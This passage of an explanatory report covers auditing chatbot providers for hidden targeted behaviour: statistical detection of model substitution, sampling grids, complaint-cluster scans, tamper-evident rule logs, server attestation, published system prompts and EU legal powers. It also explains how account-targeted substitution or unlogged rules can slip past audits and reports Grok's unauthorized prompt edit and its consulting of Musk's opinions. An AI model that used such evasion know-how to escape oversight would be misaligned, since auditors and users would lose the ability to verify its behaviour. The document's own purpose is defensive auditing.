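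Honest providers use different settings, so the method finds the temperature (the level of randomness) that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. It then compares the number of answers that still score above 3 with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When the researchers left out configurations that penalize repetition, the false alarm rate for the developer's own service rose to 27 percent on short answers.

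The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B. The percentages at the top are the share of requests that the substitute answered. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had at most 400.

| Substitute | Short, 5% | Short, 10% | Short, 25% | Long, 5% | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
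| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 11% | 42% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 73% | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 83% | 100% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Longer answers usually made detection easier because they gave the method more tokens to score. The exception was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, when it ran on its developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't make it easier to detect there either. The method detected the same release much more often when another company hosted it, so its similarity to the advertised model can't fully explain the difficulty. Differences in how the two companies run the model are a more likely cause, but the paper does not identify them.

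An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so an auditor could repeat it often. Repeating it helps only if the auditor has some chance of receiving the substitute.

### Random substitution and rules for accounts

All the detection rates in the table assume that the provider decides separately and at random which model answers each request. With 5 percent substitution, an auditor who sends 200 requests should then get about ten answers from the cheaper model. The chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

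Suppose the provider instead chooses 5 percent of accounts and always gives them the cheaper model. If all accounts are equally active, the cheaper model still answers 5 percent of all requests. But an auditor with one randomly chosen account has a 95 percent chance of never receiving it, no matter how many requests the auditor sends.

An auditor whose account isn't selected can't detect the substitution with this test, which would raise an alarm just as often for an honest provider. If the provider used the DeepSeek substitute for 5 percent of accounts instead of a random 5 percent of requests, a single-account auditor's detection rate on short answers would fall from 76 percent to at most about 5 percent, not counting false alarms.

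Log probability tracking has the same problem. If the provider sends only certain accounts to a different model, the hourly "x" sent from any other account will return the same probabilities as before. Both tests can also miss a rule based on the subject of a request. The letter "x" has no subject, and *API-TAIL* might include no questions on the affected subject because it draws them from ordinary conversations, code and mathematics.

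An auditor whose account was selected would receive answers from the substitute model on every request. This should make the substitution easier to detect, but *API-TAIL* did not test substitution rates above 25 percent. Its method attributes a shift across the whole batch to legitimate settings, so it might discount part of the difference when every answer comes from the substitute model. Simply comparing the answers with those from an unaffected account could work better.

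## How to sample so that small groups are reached

Because extra requests from an unaffected account can't reveal a targeted rule, an auditor has to choose accounts, questions and dates so that at least some requests meet the rule's condition. The number of requests needed depends mainly on how well the auditor can guess that condition.

### A grid of likely conditions

An auditor who can list the conditions a rule might use can test every combination of them. The attributes that Statsig's rules can check, such as country and plan, are a good start. With 5 regions, 4 account tiers and 20 topics, for example, there are 400 combinations, or *cells*. The auditor runs paired tests in each cell and sends the same questions twice, once from an account that fits the cell and once with one condition changed, such as the region.

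Suppose a rule raises the rate of bad answers from 5 to 50 percent in one cell. A single test needs 12 requests per arm by the usual formula. But 400 tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would produce about 20 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit below 5 percent. Each test may then raise a false alarm only 0.0125 percent of the time, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.84:

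n = (3.84 + 0.84)² × 0.2975 / 0.2025 = 32.2

That rounds up to 33 requests per arm, or 26,400 in total. Fisher's exact test needs 41 per arm, or 32,800 in total. With random sampling, detecting a change in one cell from the overall average would take about 600,000 requests per arm if all 400 cells were equally common.

Testing in two rounds nearly halves the number of requests. A first round with 16 requests per arm and no correction would flag about 21 cells, 20 of them by mistake. A second round with 28 new requests per arm in just those cells would remove most of the mistakes. Together, the rounds would take about 14,000 requests and have roughly the same power as a single round. If the auditor already knows that 5 percent of answers are normally bad in every cell, one arm is enough. Sending 15 requests to each cell and flagging those with at least six bad answers would take 6,000 requests.

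The Bonferroni correction grows slowly, but each new attribute multiplies the number of cells:

| Attributes in the grid | Cells | Requests per arm | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, tier and topic | 400 | 33 | 26,400 |
| Also phone or computer | 800 | 35 | 56,000 |
| Also three age groups | 2,400 | 39 | 187,200 |
| Also ten languages | 24,000 | 46 | 2,208,000 |

An auditor inside the company can draw logged requests from each cell and mainly pays for grading. An outside auditor also needs accounts, at least one for each of the 20 combinations of region and tier. If a rule covers only 20 percent of the accounts in a combination, the auditor needs 14 accounts there for a 95 percent chance of including an affected one, or 280 accounts across all 20 combinations.

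The grid misses any condition that isn't on the list. It can also miss a listed condition if both arms of the comparison meet it. For example, if a rule applies to a topic in every region, changing the region won't change the answers, so the auditor needs older answers to the same questions for comparison.

### Testing pairs of attributes

Testing only pairs of attribute values takes fewer requests. The values of the six attributes in the last row of the table form 691 pairs, and each request counts toward 15 of them. But looking at pairs dilutes the effect of a rule with three conditions. If the rule covers one region, one tier and one topic, it affects only a quarter of the requests for that region and topic (assuming equal numbers from each tier), and the 45-point rise shrinks to about 11 points.

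In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues used this design to look for biases in 14 language models. They invented 10,000 Indian personas with six identity attributes and asked each model to rate every persona on 82 questionnaire items. They tested only the 738 pairs of values that at least 50 personas shared, which left out 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status. They then built small matched sets of personas to test caste and class directly, and found that the two interacted in 12 of the 13 open models, an effect the large sample had missed.

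The auditor also has to decide what result to expect for each pair of attributes. If free accounts get a weaker model and legal questions are hard, free users will get especially bad legal advice even if no rule targets that combination. Rahul and colleagues tested a common criterion, which flags a pair if its result is further from the average than the result for either attribute alone. In synthetic data with no interactions, it wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs.

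The researchers' own method adds up the separate effects of all six attributes, then flags only what this sum can't explain. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset and found 84 percent of the interactions that the researchers planted. It was less reliable when they rounded answers to a questionnaire scale, raising at least one false alarm in 20 percent of datasets. An auditor would also need a separate test for single attributes, because this method is designed not to flag a rule that depends only on region or only on topic.

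### Searching for groups nobody listed

Testing each attribute separately can miss even an extreme difference between groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a system that accepts only black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the system accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women or white men. They call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*.

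An auditor who wants to check every possible group in a large set of graded answers is limited more by computing time than by the amount of data. Kearns and colleagues prove that this task is as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance, a known problem in machine learning. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always solve it, even for groups defined by a simple list of attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway, and the researchers used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

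However, their definition of unfairness is poorly suited to narrowly targeted changes. It multiplies the size of the disparity by the group's share of the population and ignores the result if it is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.01, a system could do anything to a group that makes up 0.1% of the population and still pass.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed a faster search called *bias scan*. It considers groups that include any set of values for each attribute, such as two regions, one tier and three topics. The 400-cell grid contains about 488 million groups of this kind. An auditor would first estimate the normal probability of a bad answer to each request, pᵢ, and then give each group the score

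max over q of [log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and q is the factor by which the odds of a bad answer have risen. The scan fixes its choices for every attribute except one, such as topic. It then ranks the topics by how anomalous they are, which means it has to check only a few sets of topics instead of all 1,048,575. It repeats this for each attribute until the score stops rising.

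The search may find a group that scores higher only than similar groups, so the program repeats it from several random starting points, as *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains. To judge whether the highest score could be due to chance, the auditor runs the same search on simulated data in which nothing is wrong.

In Zhang and Neill's simulations, bias scan detected bias spread over several related combinations about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a regression method. The regression did better when the bias was in a single combination, as it might be with a very narrow rule.

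A group found by a search needs a second test on new data, because the search picks whatever looks worst. Zhang and Neill set aside half of their data, and in that half the groups they had found still showed bias in the same direction, but less of it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) also recommends separating the search from the test that confirms its results.

Language models can run such searches too. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), researchers planted a bias against women farmers over 65 in a medical prediction model. When GPT-6 Astra had tools for computation, it identified the exact group. An exhaustive search took less than a second but set the age limit at 70, so its group overlapped only 53 percent with the real one. The researchers had also designed that search knowing what kind of group they had planted.

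Search programs often set a minimum group size to avoid false alarms. The audit script in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) considered only groups containing 2 to 50 percent of patients. A rule that affects only one user in 1,000 would fall outside its search, however severe the effect.

### Following up suspicious results

Asking more questions wherever the first answers look bad is efficient, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for it. An auditor who checks the p-value after every answer and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually get a false alarm.

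In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a score that works like a gambler's stake. Suppose the auditor would accept a 5 percent rate of bad answers but suspects the rate is 50 percent. The stake starts at 1. Each bad answer multiplies it by 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05), and each good answer multiplies it by about 0.53 (0.5 divided by 0.95). If the true rate is 5 percent or less, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore choose each question based on the previous answers and stop at any time.

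In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew which group was failing could confirm the failure with 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who had to find the group needed more answers, but did much better than those who sampled evenly across known groups, who often passed a model that had a failing group. The simulations included only groups that made up at least 5 percent of requests, and smaller ones would be harder to find.

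### Scanning complaints for clusters

A provider could also look for unusual clusters of complaints. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) presents a method for the same problem in public health. New York City's health department wanted to spot local outbreaks from emergency room visits without knowing how many people each hospital served.

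The method examines every circle of zip codes up to 5 kilometers in radius, over every period of one to seven days ending today. For one zip code on one day, the expected number of cases is

(all cases in that zip code × all cases on that day) / all cases

The method adds these up for each circle and period to get an expected number μ, and compares it with the actual number c. If C is the total number of cases, the score for a cluster with more cases than expected is

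(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

Thousands of overlapping circles give many chances for a false alarm. To correct for this, the program shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times and records the highest score each time. A cluster in the real data is significant at the 5 percent level if its score ranks in the top 50 when added to those 999 scores.

In a test on past data, the strongest signal by home address was for February 9, 2002. Over two days, 63 people from 17 zip codes had gone to the emergency room with diarrhea, compared with an expected 34.7. A citywide outbreak, probably of rotavirus, began the next day.

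A chatbot provider could use regions, plans or topics in place of zip codes. In the earlier example, a service gets a million requests a day and one complaint for every 100 bad answers, and a rule affects one request in 1,000. The rule raises complaints from the affected group from one every two days to five a day. Over two days, the provider would receive about ten complaints from that group instead of the expected one, which would happen by chance about once in nine million times. The same change would take more than a year to detect in the total number of complaints.

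This method works only if users notice the bad answers and the provider records the right attributes with each complaint. It compares each group with its own recent past (30 days in New York), so a rule that has been in force for longer looks normal. It can't detect a change that affects everyone at once. Gaps in the data can also cause false alarms. The first version in New York raised several because hospitals had failed to send their records.

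An auditor can arrange topics in a tree, with "medicine" as a branch and a particular vaccine as a leaf. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains a related method called TreeScan, which tests all the leaves and branches together and corrects for the number of tests. Of the 44 TreeScan studies that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed, 26 looked for side effects of drugs or vaccines. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes a version that also searches across time periods and compares each patient only with themselves. For a chatbot, this comparison would cancel out lasting differences between users, such as their subscription plans. Li and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms increase in small samples when some outcomes have no background cases, as would often happen with very specific topics.

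### Test accounts or volunteers

An outside auditor has to get answers through either test accounts or real users. Test accounts give more control. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes two audits of TikTok. One used 68 automated accounts to study recommendations on divisive topics. The other compared ads shown to minors and adults with the same interests, as in a paired test. TikTok did not seem to target labeled ads at minors, but unlabeled promotional videos closely matched the interests of the minors' accounts.

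KInIT's staff had to create these accounts partly by hand because of phone checks and CAPTCHAs. They wrote their own browser software, since standard automation tools leave signs that platforms look for, and connected through proxies in the right countries. They also had to repair the software when the platforms changed their interfaces. An AI model labeled the type of ad correctly about 90 percent of the time. Both the model and the human checkers had trouble labeling the political videos, and the researchers dropped that topic.

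Auditors can use test accounts to check for behavior changes that depend on traits they can imitate, such as country, age and subscription, without exposing anyone's private data. Years of chat history are much harder to imitate, and a provider that recognizes the test accounts can treat them differently.

Volunteers bring their real histories to an audit. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues studied targeted advertising with a browser extension that recorded the ads people saw for two weeks. In the second week, it also swapped each person's ads with those of a random partner. Of 5,600 people who completed a screening survey, 1,310 signed up. The researchers invited 600 of those who signed up, of whom 402 set up the software and 244 finished. The study collected 537,945 ads.

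Participants received $10 for each of three steps and $0.25 for the screening, which comes to about $11,000, or $45 for each person who finished. Staff time would be extra. At that price, a panel with a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected user would cost:

| Share of users affected | Volunteers needed | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About $13,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About $135,000 |
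| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About $13.5 million |

The Princeton election audit, with 160 accounts, would have had about a 15 percent chance of including a user affected by a rule that targets one in 1,000 users. An audit that includes such a user must still detect the change. To test 2,995 accounts separately for a jump from 5 to 50 percent, an auditor would need 39 requests per arm from each account, or about 234,000 requests across both arms.

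Recruiting from the targeted group can greatly reduce the sample size needed. If a rule affects one user in 100,000 but one election official in 50, then 149 election officials are enough. Uber's Greyball would have been much easier to find with a panel of city inspectors than with a random sample of riders.

Volunteers must agree to let researchers see their data, and chat histories are usually more sensitive than ads. Lam and colleagues let participants view everything the extension had collected and delete what they wanted. Sixty-two of the 244 deleted something, typically about nine ads. This protection is sensible, but people may delete the material that shows special treatment. The study also required a computer and the Chrome browser, so it could not have detected a rule that targeted people who use only phones.

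A provider can more easily spot a panel that sends the same test questions from hundreds of accounts than one that records ordinary use. The test questions may also enter users' memory stores and affect later answers. For both reasons, it makes sense to have each volunteer send only a few. If the model's answers differ between groups, the auditor can try to reproduce the difference with test accounts, changing one attribute at a time.

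### When to test

An auditor should send both halves of a paired test at nearly the same time, as Wang and colleagues did. But identical requests arriving together from many accounts are easy to recognize, so the auditor might vary the wording and spread the pairs over a few hours.

An audit in a single random week has about a 2 percent chance of coinciding with a rule that lasts one week of the year. Continuous sampling avoids this but spreads the requests thinly. If the auditor divides the 26,400 requests for the 400-cell grid evenly over a year, each week gets about 500. That is about 100 per region, plenty to detect a large change across a whole region, but only one or two per cell. To detect a one-week rule in a single cell, the auditor would need about 6,000 requests every week, or 312,000 a year, even with a known baseline.

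Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. The auditor can use a stricter threshold or check each alarm with a second test.

To catch changes made after an audit ends, the auditor should repeat part of it at secret, random times, with some new questions and with accounts that the provider can't link to the first round. Ordinary model updates will have changed many answers by then, so the auditor should compare the change in each cell with the change in the others. If bad answers have risen from 5 to 8 percent in nearly every cell but to 50 percent in one, an ordinary update is unlikely to be the only cause.

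### A rule for one person

Anyone could discover that ChatGPT refused to write the name David Mayer, because the rule depended on the name in the answer. But if a rule depends on one person's account, a sample that leaves out that account cannot reveal the rule, even if it includes every other user.

An auditor could invite people who seem likely to be singled out, such as a journalist investigating the provider or someone suing it, and compare the answers the model gives them with those it gives similar users. If the auditor doesn't think to invite someone who is targeted, that person would have to become suspicious and run the comparison themselves. Even then, a difference could come from their chat history or a staged rollout, and they would have no second account like their own to rule out these causes.

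## Records and proofs from inside the provider

A journalist who suspects that a chatbot treats her differently has only one account and nothing to compare it with. The provider's staff are in a much better position to check, because any rule written for her account must exist somewhere as a line of configuration for the servers to read.

A rule that affects fewer accounts is harder to find by sampling, but easier for an inspector with the full list of rules to find. If a provider has 5,000 active rules, a short program can count the accounts each one matches and sort the rules from fewest matches to most. The rule for the journalist would appear near the top, even if she sent only one message a month.

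Inspecting a provider's records reveals only differences that someone wrote down. ChatGPT suggested restaurants in Singapore to a user who had left, though no rule required it to, so an inspector also has to compare answers.

### What an inspector would check

The inspector first needs a complete list of the conditional rules in force. It should cover feature flags, router conditions, paragraphs that the server inserts into the system prompt, blocked names and websites, and any separately trained copy of the model. Each entry should give the rule's condition, effect, owner, purpose and end date.

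Two ordinary features of flag software can make such a list misleading. A rule can refer to a saved segment of users, so someone can add a person to the segment without changing the rule. Some software, including Statsig's, can also keep private attributes out of its logs. The inspector should therefore get a current count of matching accounts from the servers instead of relying on the wording of a rule. A rule for Android users in Portland with a certain app version sounds broad but might match one person.

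Staff who compile the list by hand could forget a rule or leave one out. It would be safer if the servers ignored any rule not in the log and stored each answer with the identifiers of the rules that shaped it.

A list of today's rules would omit one that ran for a week in June, so the provider also needs a log of every change, its author and the number of accounts affected. To make tampering evident, the log can use a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data that changes if anyone edits the data. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

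hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 50 in a log of 1,000 entries, all the hashes from h₅₀ to h₁₀₀₀ change. An outsider who kept a copy of the original h₁₀₀₀ will notice. Without an outside copy, the provider could recalculate the whole chain and nobody would know. Large logs often arrange the hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree, which lets a checker confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million using only about 20 hashes. Both designs can expose a change to an old entry, but not a rule that nobody entered in the first place.

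Reviewers looking for targeted changes should start with the rules that affect the fewest accounts or requests. Engineers usually do the reverse and review changes more carefully the more users they reach, because mistakes there do the most damage. Reviewers need both counts because a rule can apply to every account but affect very few requests, as ChatGPT's block on the name Brian Hood did.

Many rules that apply to only a few accounts will be harmless, such as those developers write to try unfinished features on their own accounts. Reviewers can set aside staff accounts and users who signed up for a test. Someone who knows the review threshold could hide one target among a thousand random accounts, so reviewers should also look for rules that list accounts by name and check a random sample of the larger rules.

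### An example of a log entry

Suppose a reviewer finds this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New rule, created October 27, 2026, at 23:42 |
| Author | An engineer on the growth team |
| Approved by | The same engineer |
| Condition | Account is in segment "pilot-c" and the topic is elections |
| Effect | Adds paragraph 88 to the system prompt |
| Accounts matched | 3 |
| Requests affected on the first day | 41 |
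| Purpose | "Tone test" |
| End date | None |

The reviewer would want to read paragraph 88 and find out who the three people are, how the engineer chose them and whether they agreed to take part. The stated purpose is also suspicious, because three accounts are too few to show how users in general like a new tone, and a tone test has no obvious reason to cover only elections. The engineer approved the change alone, late at night, a week before the US midterms, and set no end date.

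There could still be an innocent explanation. The three accounts might belong to employees who check election answers before a release, and the reviewer could check this against a staff list. If they belong to reporters, the reviewer should save the evidence and compare the answers those accounts get with and without the paragraph.

Companies have started to build some of the tools for this kind of review. Anthropic, for example, has made it easier to audit changes to Claude Code's system prompt.

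### Replaying real requests

In a *replay test*, the provider runs a real request twice more, once with everything the server originally added and once without the user-specific settings. This paired test uses the accounts of interest and their real histories, and can reveal differences caused by memory as well as by rules.

The provider has to use the original model version, memories and search results, because any of these may have changed since. It also has to run both versions several times and subtract the ordinary variation between answers, as the Princeton researchers did in their election audit. If a difference remains, the tester can restore the settings one at a time to find the cause. Some requests are unsuitable for this test, such as one that led an agent to send an email, because repeating it could send the email again.

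The log can greatly reduce the number of requests to replay. Suppose a provider has 2,000 rules that each affect few accounts, and wants to know whether any of them raises the rate of bad answers from 5 to 50 percent. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests, the usual formula gives 38 requests per arm for each rule, or 152,000 answers in all. Detecting one such rule from the overall average could take millions of answers. A rule for one person may have fewer than 38 requests to replay, but the reviewer can then read the rule and the answers.

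### Proof that everyone gets the same software

Apple, Meta and Google have built AI services that make it hard even for their own staff to single out a user. They did this to protect private data, but it also limits some targeted changes to model behavior.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that runs AI requests too demanding for a phone. The service requires *non-targetability*, meaning that nobody can try to compromise particular users' data without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system. The phone therefore sends its request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. It also attaches a single-use token that proves it is a legitimate device without identifying it. Apple's load balancer then offers the phone a set of servers without being able to identify the user, and the phone encrypts the request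 so that only those servers can read it.

Before sending anything, the phone checks that each server can prove which software it is running and that this software appears in a public log. The proof, called *attestation*, is a signed statement from the server's hardware that includes a hash of the software. Apple can't remove a log entry without detection. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect the releases on a Mac and check the log's consistency.

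Suppose someone at Apple wanted to give one politician different answers and put altered software on 1 percent of the servers. Phones would reject the altered software unless it was in the log. If it was in the log, the altered servers would handle about 1 percent of everyone's requests. If the politician sent 100 requests, each to a random server, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one reached an altered server. Anyone else who sent 100 requests would have the same chance, so the change would no longer be narrowly targeted. Researchers could also eventually examine the software.

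That examination might come late, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it. A rule that lasts a week could be over before anyone outside Apple sees the code. The phone's checks also depend on software that Apple writes. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, which use hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine there. Attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest supplier could not fake it alone. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company would phase in the full set of protections there over the summer.

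Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a similar system for tasks such as summarizing unread messages. Meta has since used it for a private AI chat mode, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Cloudflare keeps the log, which makes it harder for Meta to rewrite. The log is a simple list without a Merkle tree.

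Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. It logs a hash of each prompt, so outsiders can learn that a prompt has changed but can't read the new one. Several logged versions could also be valid at once. Anonymous routing should stop Meta from choosing a version for a particular person, but the system picks servers partly by region, so versions might still differ by region.

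Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists the risk that an insider could identify and target specific users. Google also uses a relay and anonymous tokens, and it publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. But when the service launched, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including the relay and the log. In its review of Meta's service, NCC Group (2025) warned that its time was limited and that the code might change before launch.

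These systems can prove that users get software from the same public list, but not that they get the same treatment, because a program can behave differently with different data. WhatsApp, for instance, sends the conversation history from the phone with each request, so two people with identical software can get different answers to the same question. A program or prompt that everyone shares can also contain a condition that applies to only one topic. Researchers could find the condition in a published program, but not in one of Meta's private prompts.

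An ordinary chatbot would be harder to run this way because the provider needs information about the user's account. OpenAI's cyber safeguards depend on a user's history, and paying customers expect better models. A provider could issue anonymous tokens that reveal only a user's plan and region. With four plans and five regions, it could still treat 20 large groups differently, but it could not use the tokens to single out a person.

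### What published system prompts reveal

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the unauthorized edit of May 2025. In a statement reprinted by IT-Online, the company promised that the public could review every change. It put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Anyone can search a published prompt for instructions about a topic and compare it with earlier versions. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then published a new instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, so readers could see its exact wording and test whether it worked.

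Published prompts can also contain very narrow rules. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison quotes an instruction telling OpenAI's Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. A benchmark probably wouldn't reveal this rule, but anyone can find it by reading the prompt.

A published system prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI partly blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating those prompts by hand, and he recommended publishing each new version automatically.

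The updates later stopped or slowed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that xAI had last updated the prompts in December 2025. The prompts were still public in August 2026 on the company's GitHub page, which now uses the name SpaceXAI.

A published system prompt may be only a template, even if it is accurate and current. *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* ("Learning from the prompts of Grok and Claude"), by the Chinese blogger 大林AI (2025), reproduces the Grok 3 prompt, copied soon after xAI released it. The prompt has slots for the user's instructions and preferred style, and one called "dynamic_prompt". The server fills these slots when a request arrives, so the public file doesn't contain their text. xAI could therefore insert a paragraph for one account without changing that file. There is no evidence that xAI did so, but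 the file can't be used to rule it out.

Most large companies publish less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but not the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no such disclosure for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or three Chinese companies.

Users can ask a chatbot to print its prompt, but the result is hard to verify. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then added that it might be a display bug and that text resembling the prompt might have come from a web search.

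A provider could offer better evidence by giving users a hash of each paragraph it added to their request, along with a public list of all the paragraphs in use. A user could then spot an added paragraph that was missing from the list. The provider would have to hash its own text separately from the user's memories, or every user's hashes would be unique. A dishonest provider could still add a paragraph without giving the user its hash.

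### Privacy, security, cost and dishonest insiders

A log of targeted accounts could do harm by identifying people the provider had flagged for suicidal messages, or reporters it had given early access to a feature. Reviewers can do most of their work with the conditions that trigger each change and the number of accounts affected, and ask for identities only when something looks wrong. In a replay test, software can compare the answers and release only the scores. But a privacy rule that hides small groups, like the one in Anthropic's Clio, would hide the groups reviewers are looking for, so reviewers would need an exemption.

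Strong privacy can also make replay tests impossible for the provider. Apple's service, for example, deletes each request after answering it. On WhatsApp, the user's phone could in principle run the test instead, since it holds the conversation history and could send a request with and without that history.

Providers have a good argument against publishing all their rules. A hacker who knows the exact threshold of an abuse filter can stay just below it. The provider could instead publish only a hash of each rule and show the rule itself to an inspector. The inspector can check that the rule matches the hash, so the provider can't secretly substitute a more acceptable one. The provider still has to trust the inspector with valuable secrets.

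The cost is probably manageable for a large company. At ten minutes per rule, a first review of 2,000 rules would take one person about 333 hours, or just over eight weeks of full-time work. After that, reviewers would only need to examine changes. Rebuilding old systems so that every rule passes through one log could cost much more.

Dishonest insiders are harder to guard against. Anyone who can change the servers may be able to make them accept an unlogged rule, just as whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around xAI's review. An outside copy of the log protects only the entries that reach it, so it would not show such a rule.

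Answers saved by volunteer users would provide an independent check on the log. An inspector could try to reproduce them with the settings it records. If one volunteer's answers repeatedly differ from the replays by more than chance would explain, the log has probably left something out. The inspector would have to control the replay, and would again need volunteers from the targeted group. If senior management wanted to hide a rule, an employee with documents might still be most likely to expose it, as with Greyball.

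### What outsiders can legally demand

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

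These three articles concern the model and don't mention settings for individual accounts. A feature flag for one ChatGPT account is part of the product around the model. The Commission could argue that it needs the flags to assess a risk. It might also use Article 75, which gives its AI Office supervisory powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. But the act doesn't generally require companies to treat chatbot users alike, so the Commission would have to connect a rule aimed at particular users to some other breach, such as a banned form of manipulation.

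The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific about prompts. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to describe how their model should behave, list the topics it should refuse and provide the system prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI have signed the chapter, while Meta declined. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that outside evaluators should receive the prompt too. However, the code refers to "the system prompt" as if there were only one, so a company could provide its standard text without revealing a paragraph it adds for three accounts.

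The Digital Services Act gives the Commission more direct access to how a product works, but only for very large online platforms and search engines it has designated. Article 69 lets inspectors demand access to a company's IT systems and algorithms and an explanation of them, which could include rules for individual accounts. The Act applies more clearly to Grok's replies on X than to a separate chatbot, because the Commission designated X in 2023.

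Researchers have narrower rights. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from a designated service to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules list A/B test results as an example of such data, so it seems plausible that researchers could request a list of experiments and the number of users in each. A rule that targets one person would be harder to present as a systemic risk, and the company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

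The person affected may have a better claim under the GDPR, which gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them. The 80 ChatGPT users relied on it to obtain their chat histories, and a label on someone's account is arguably personal data too. A journalist in the EU could ask for every segment and flag linked to her account, though she would depend on the provider to give a complete answer.
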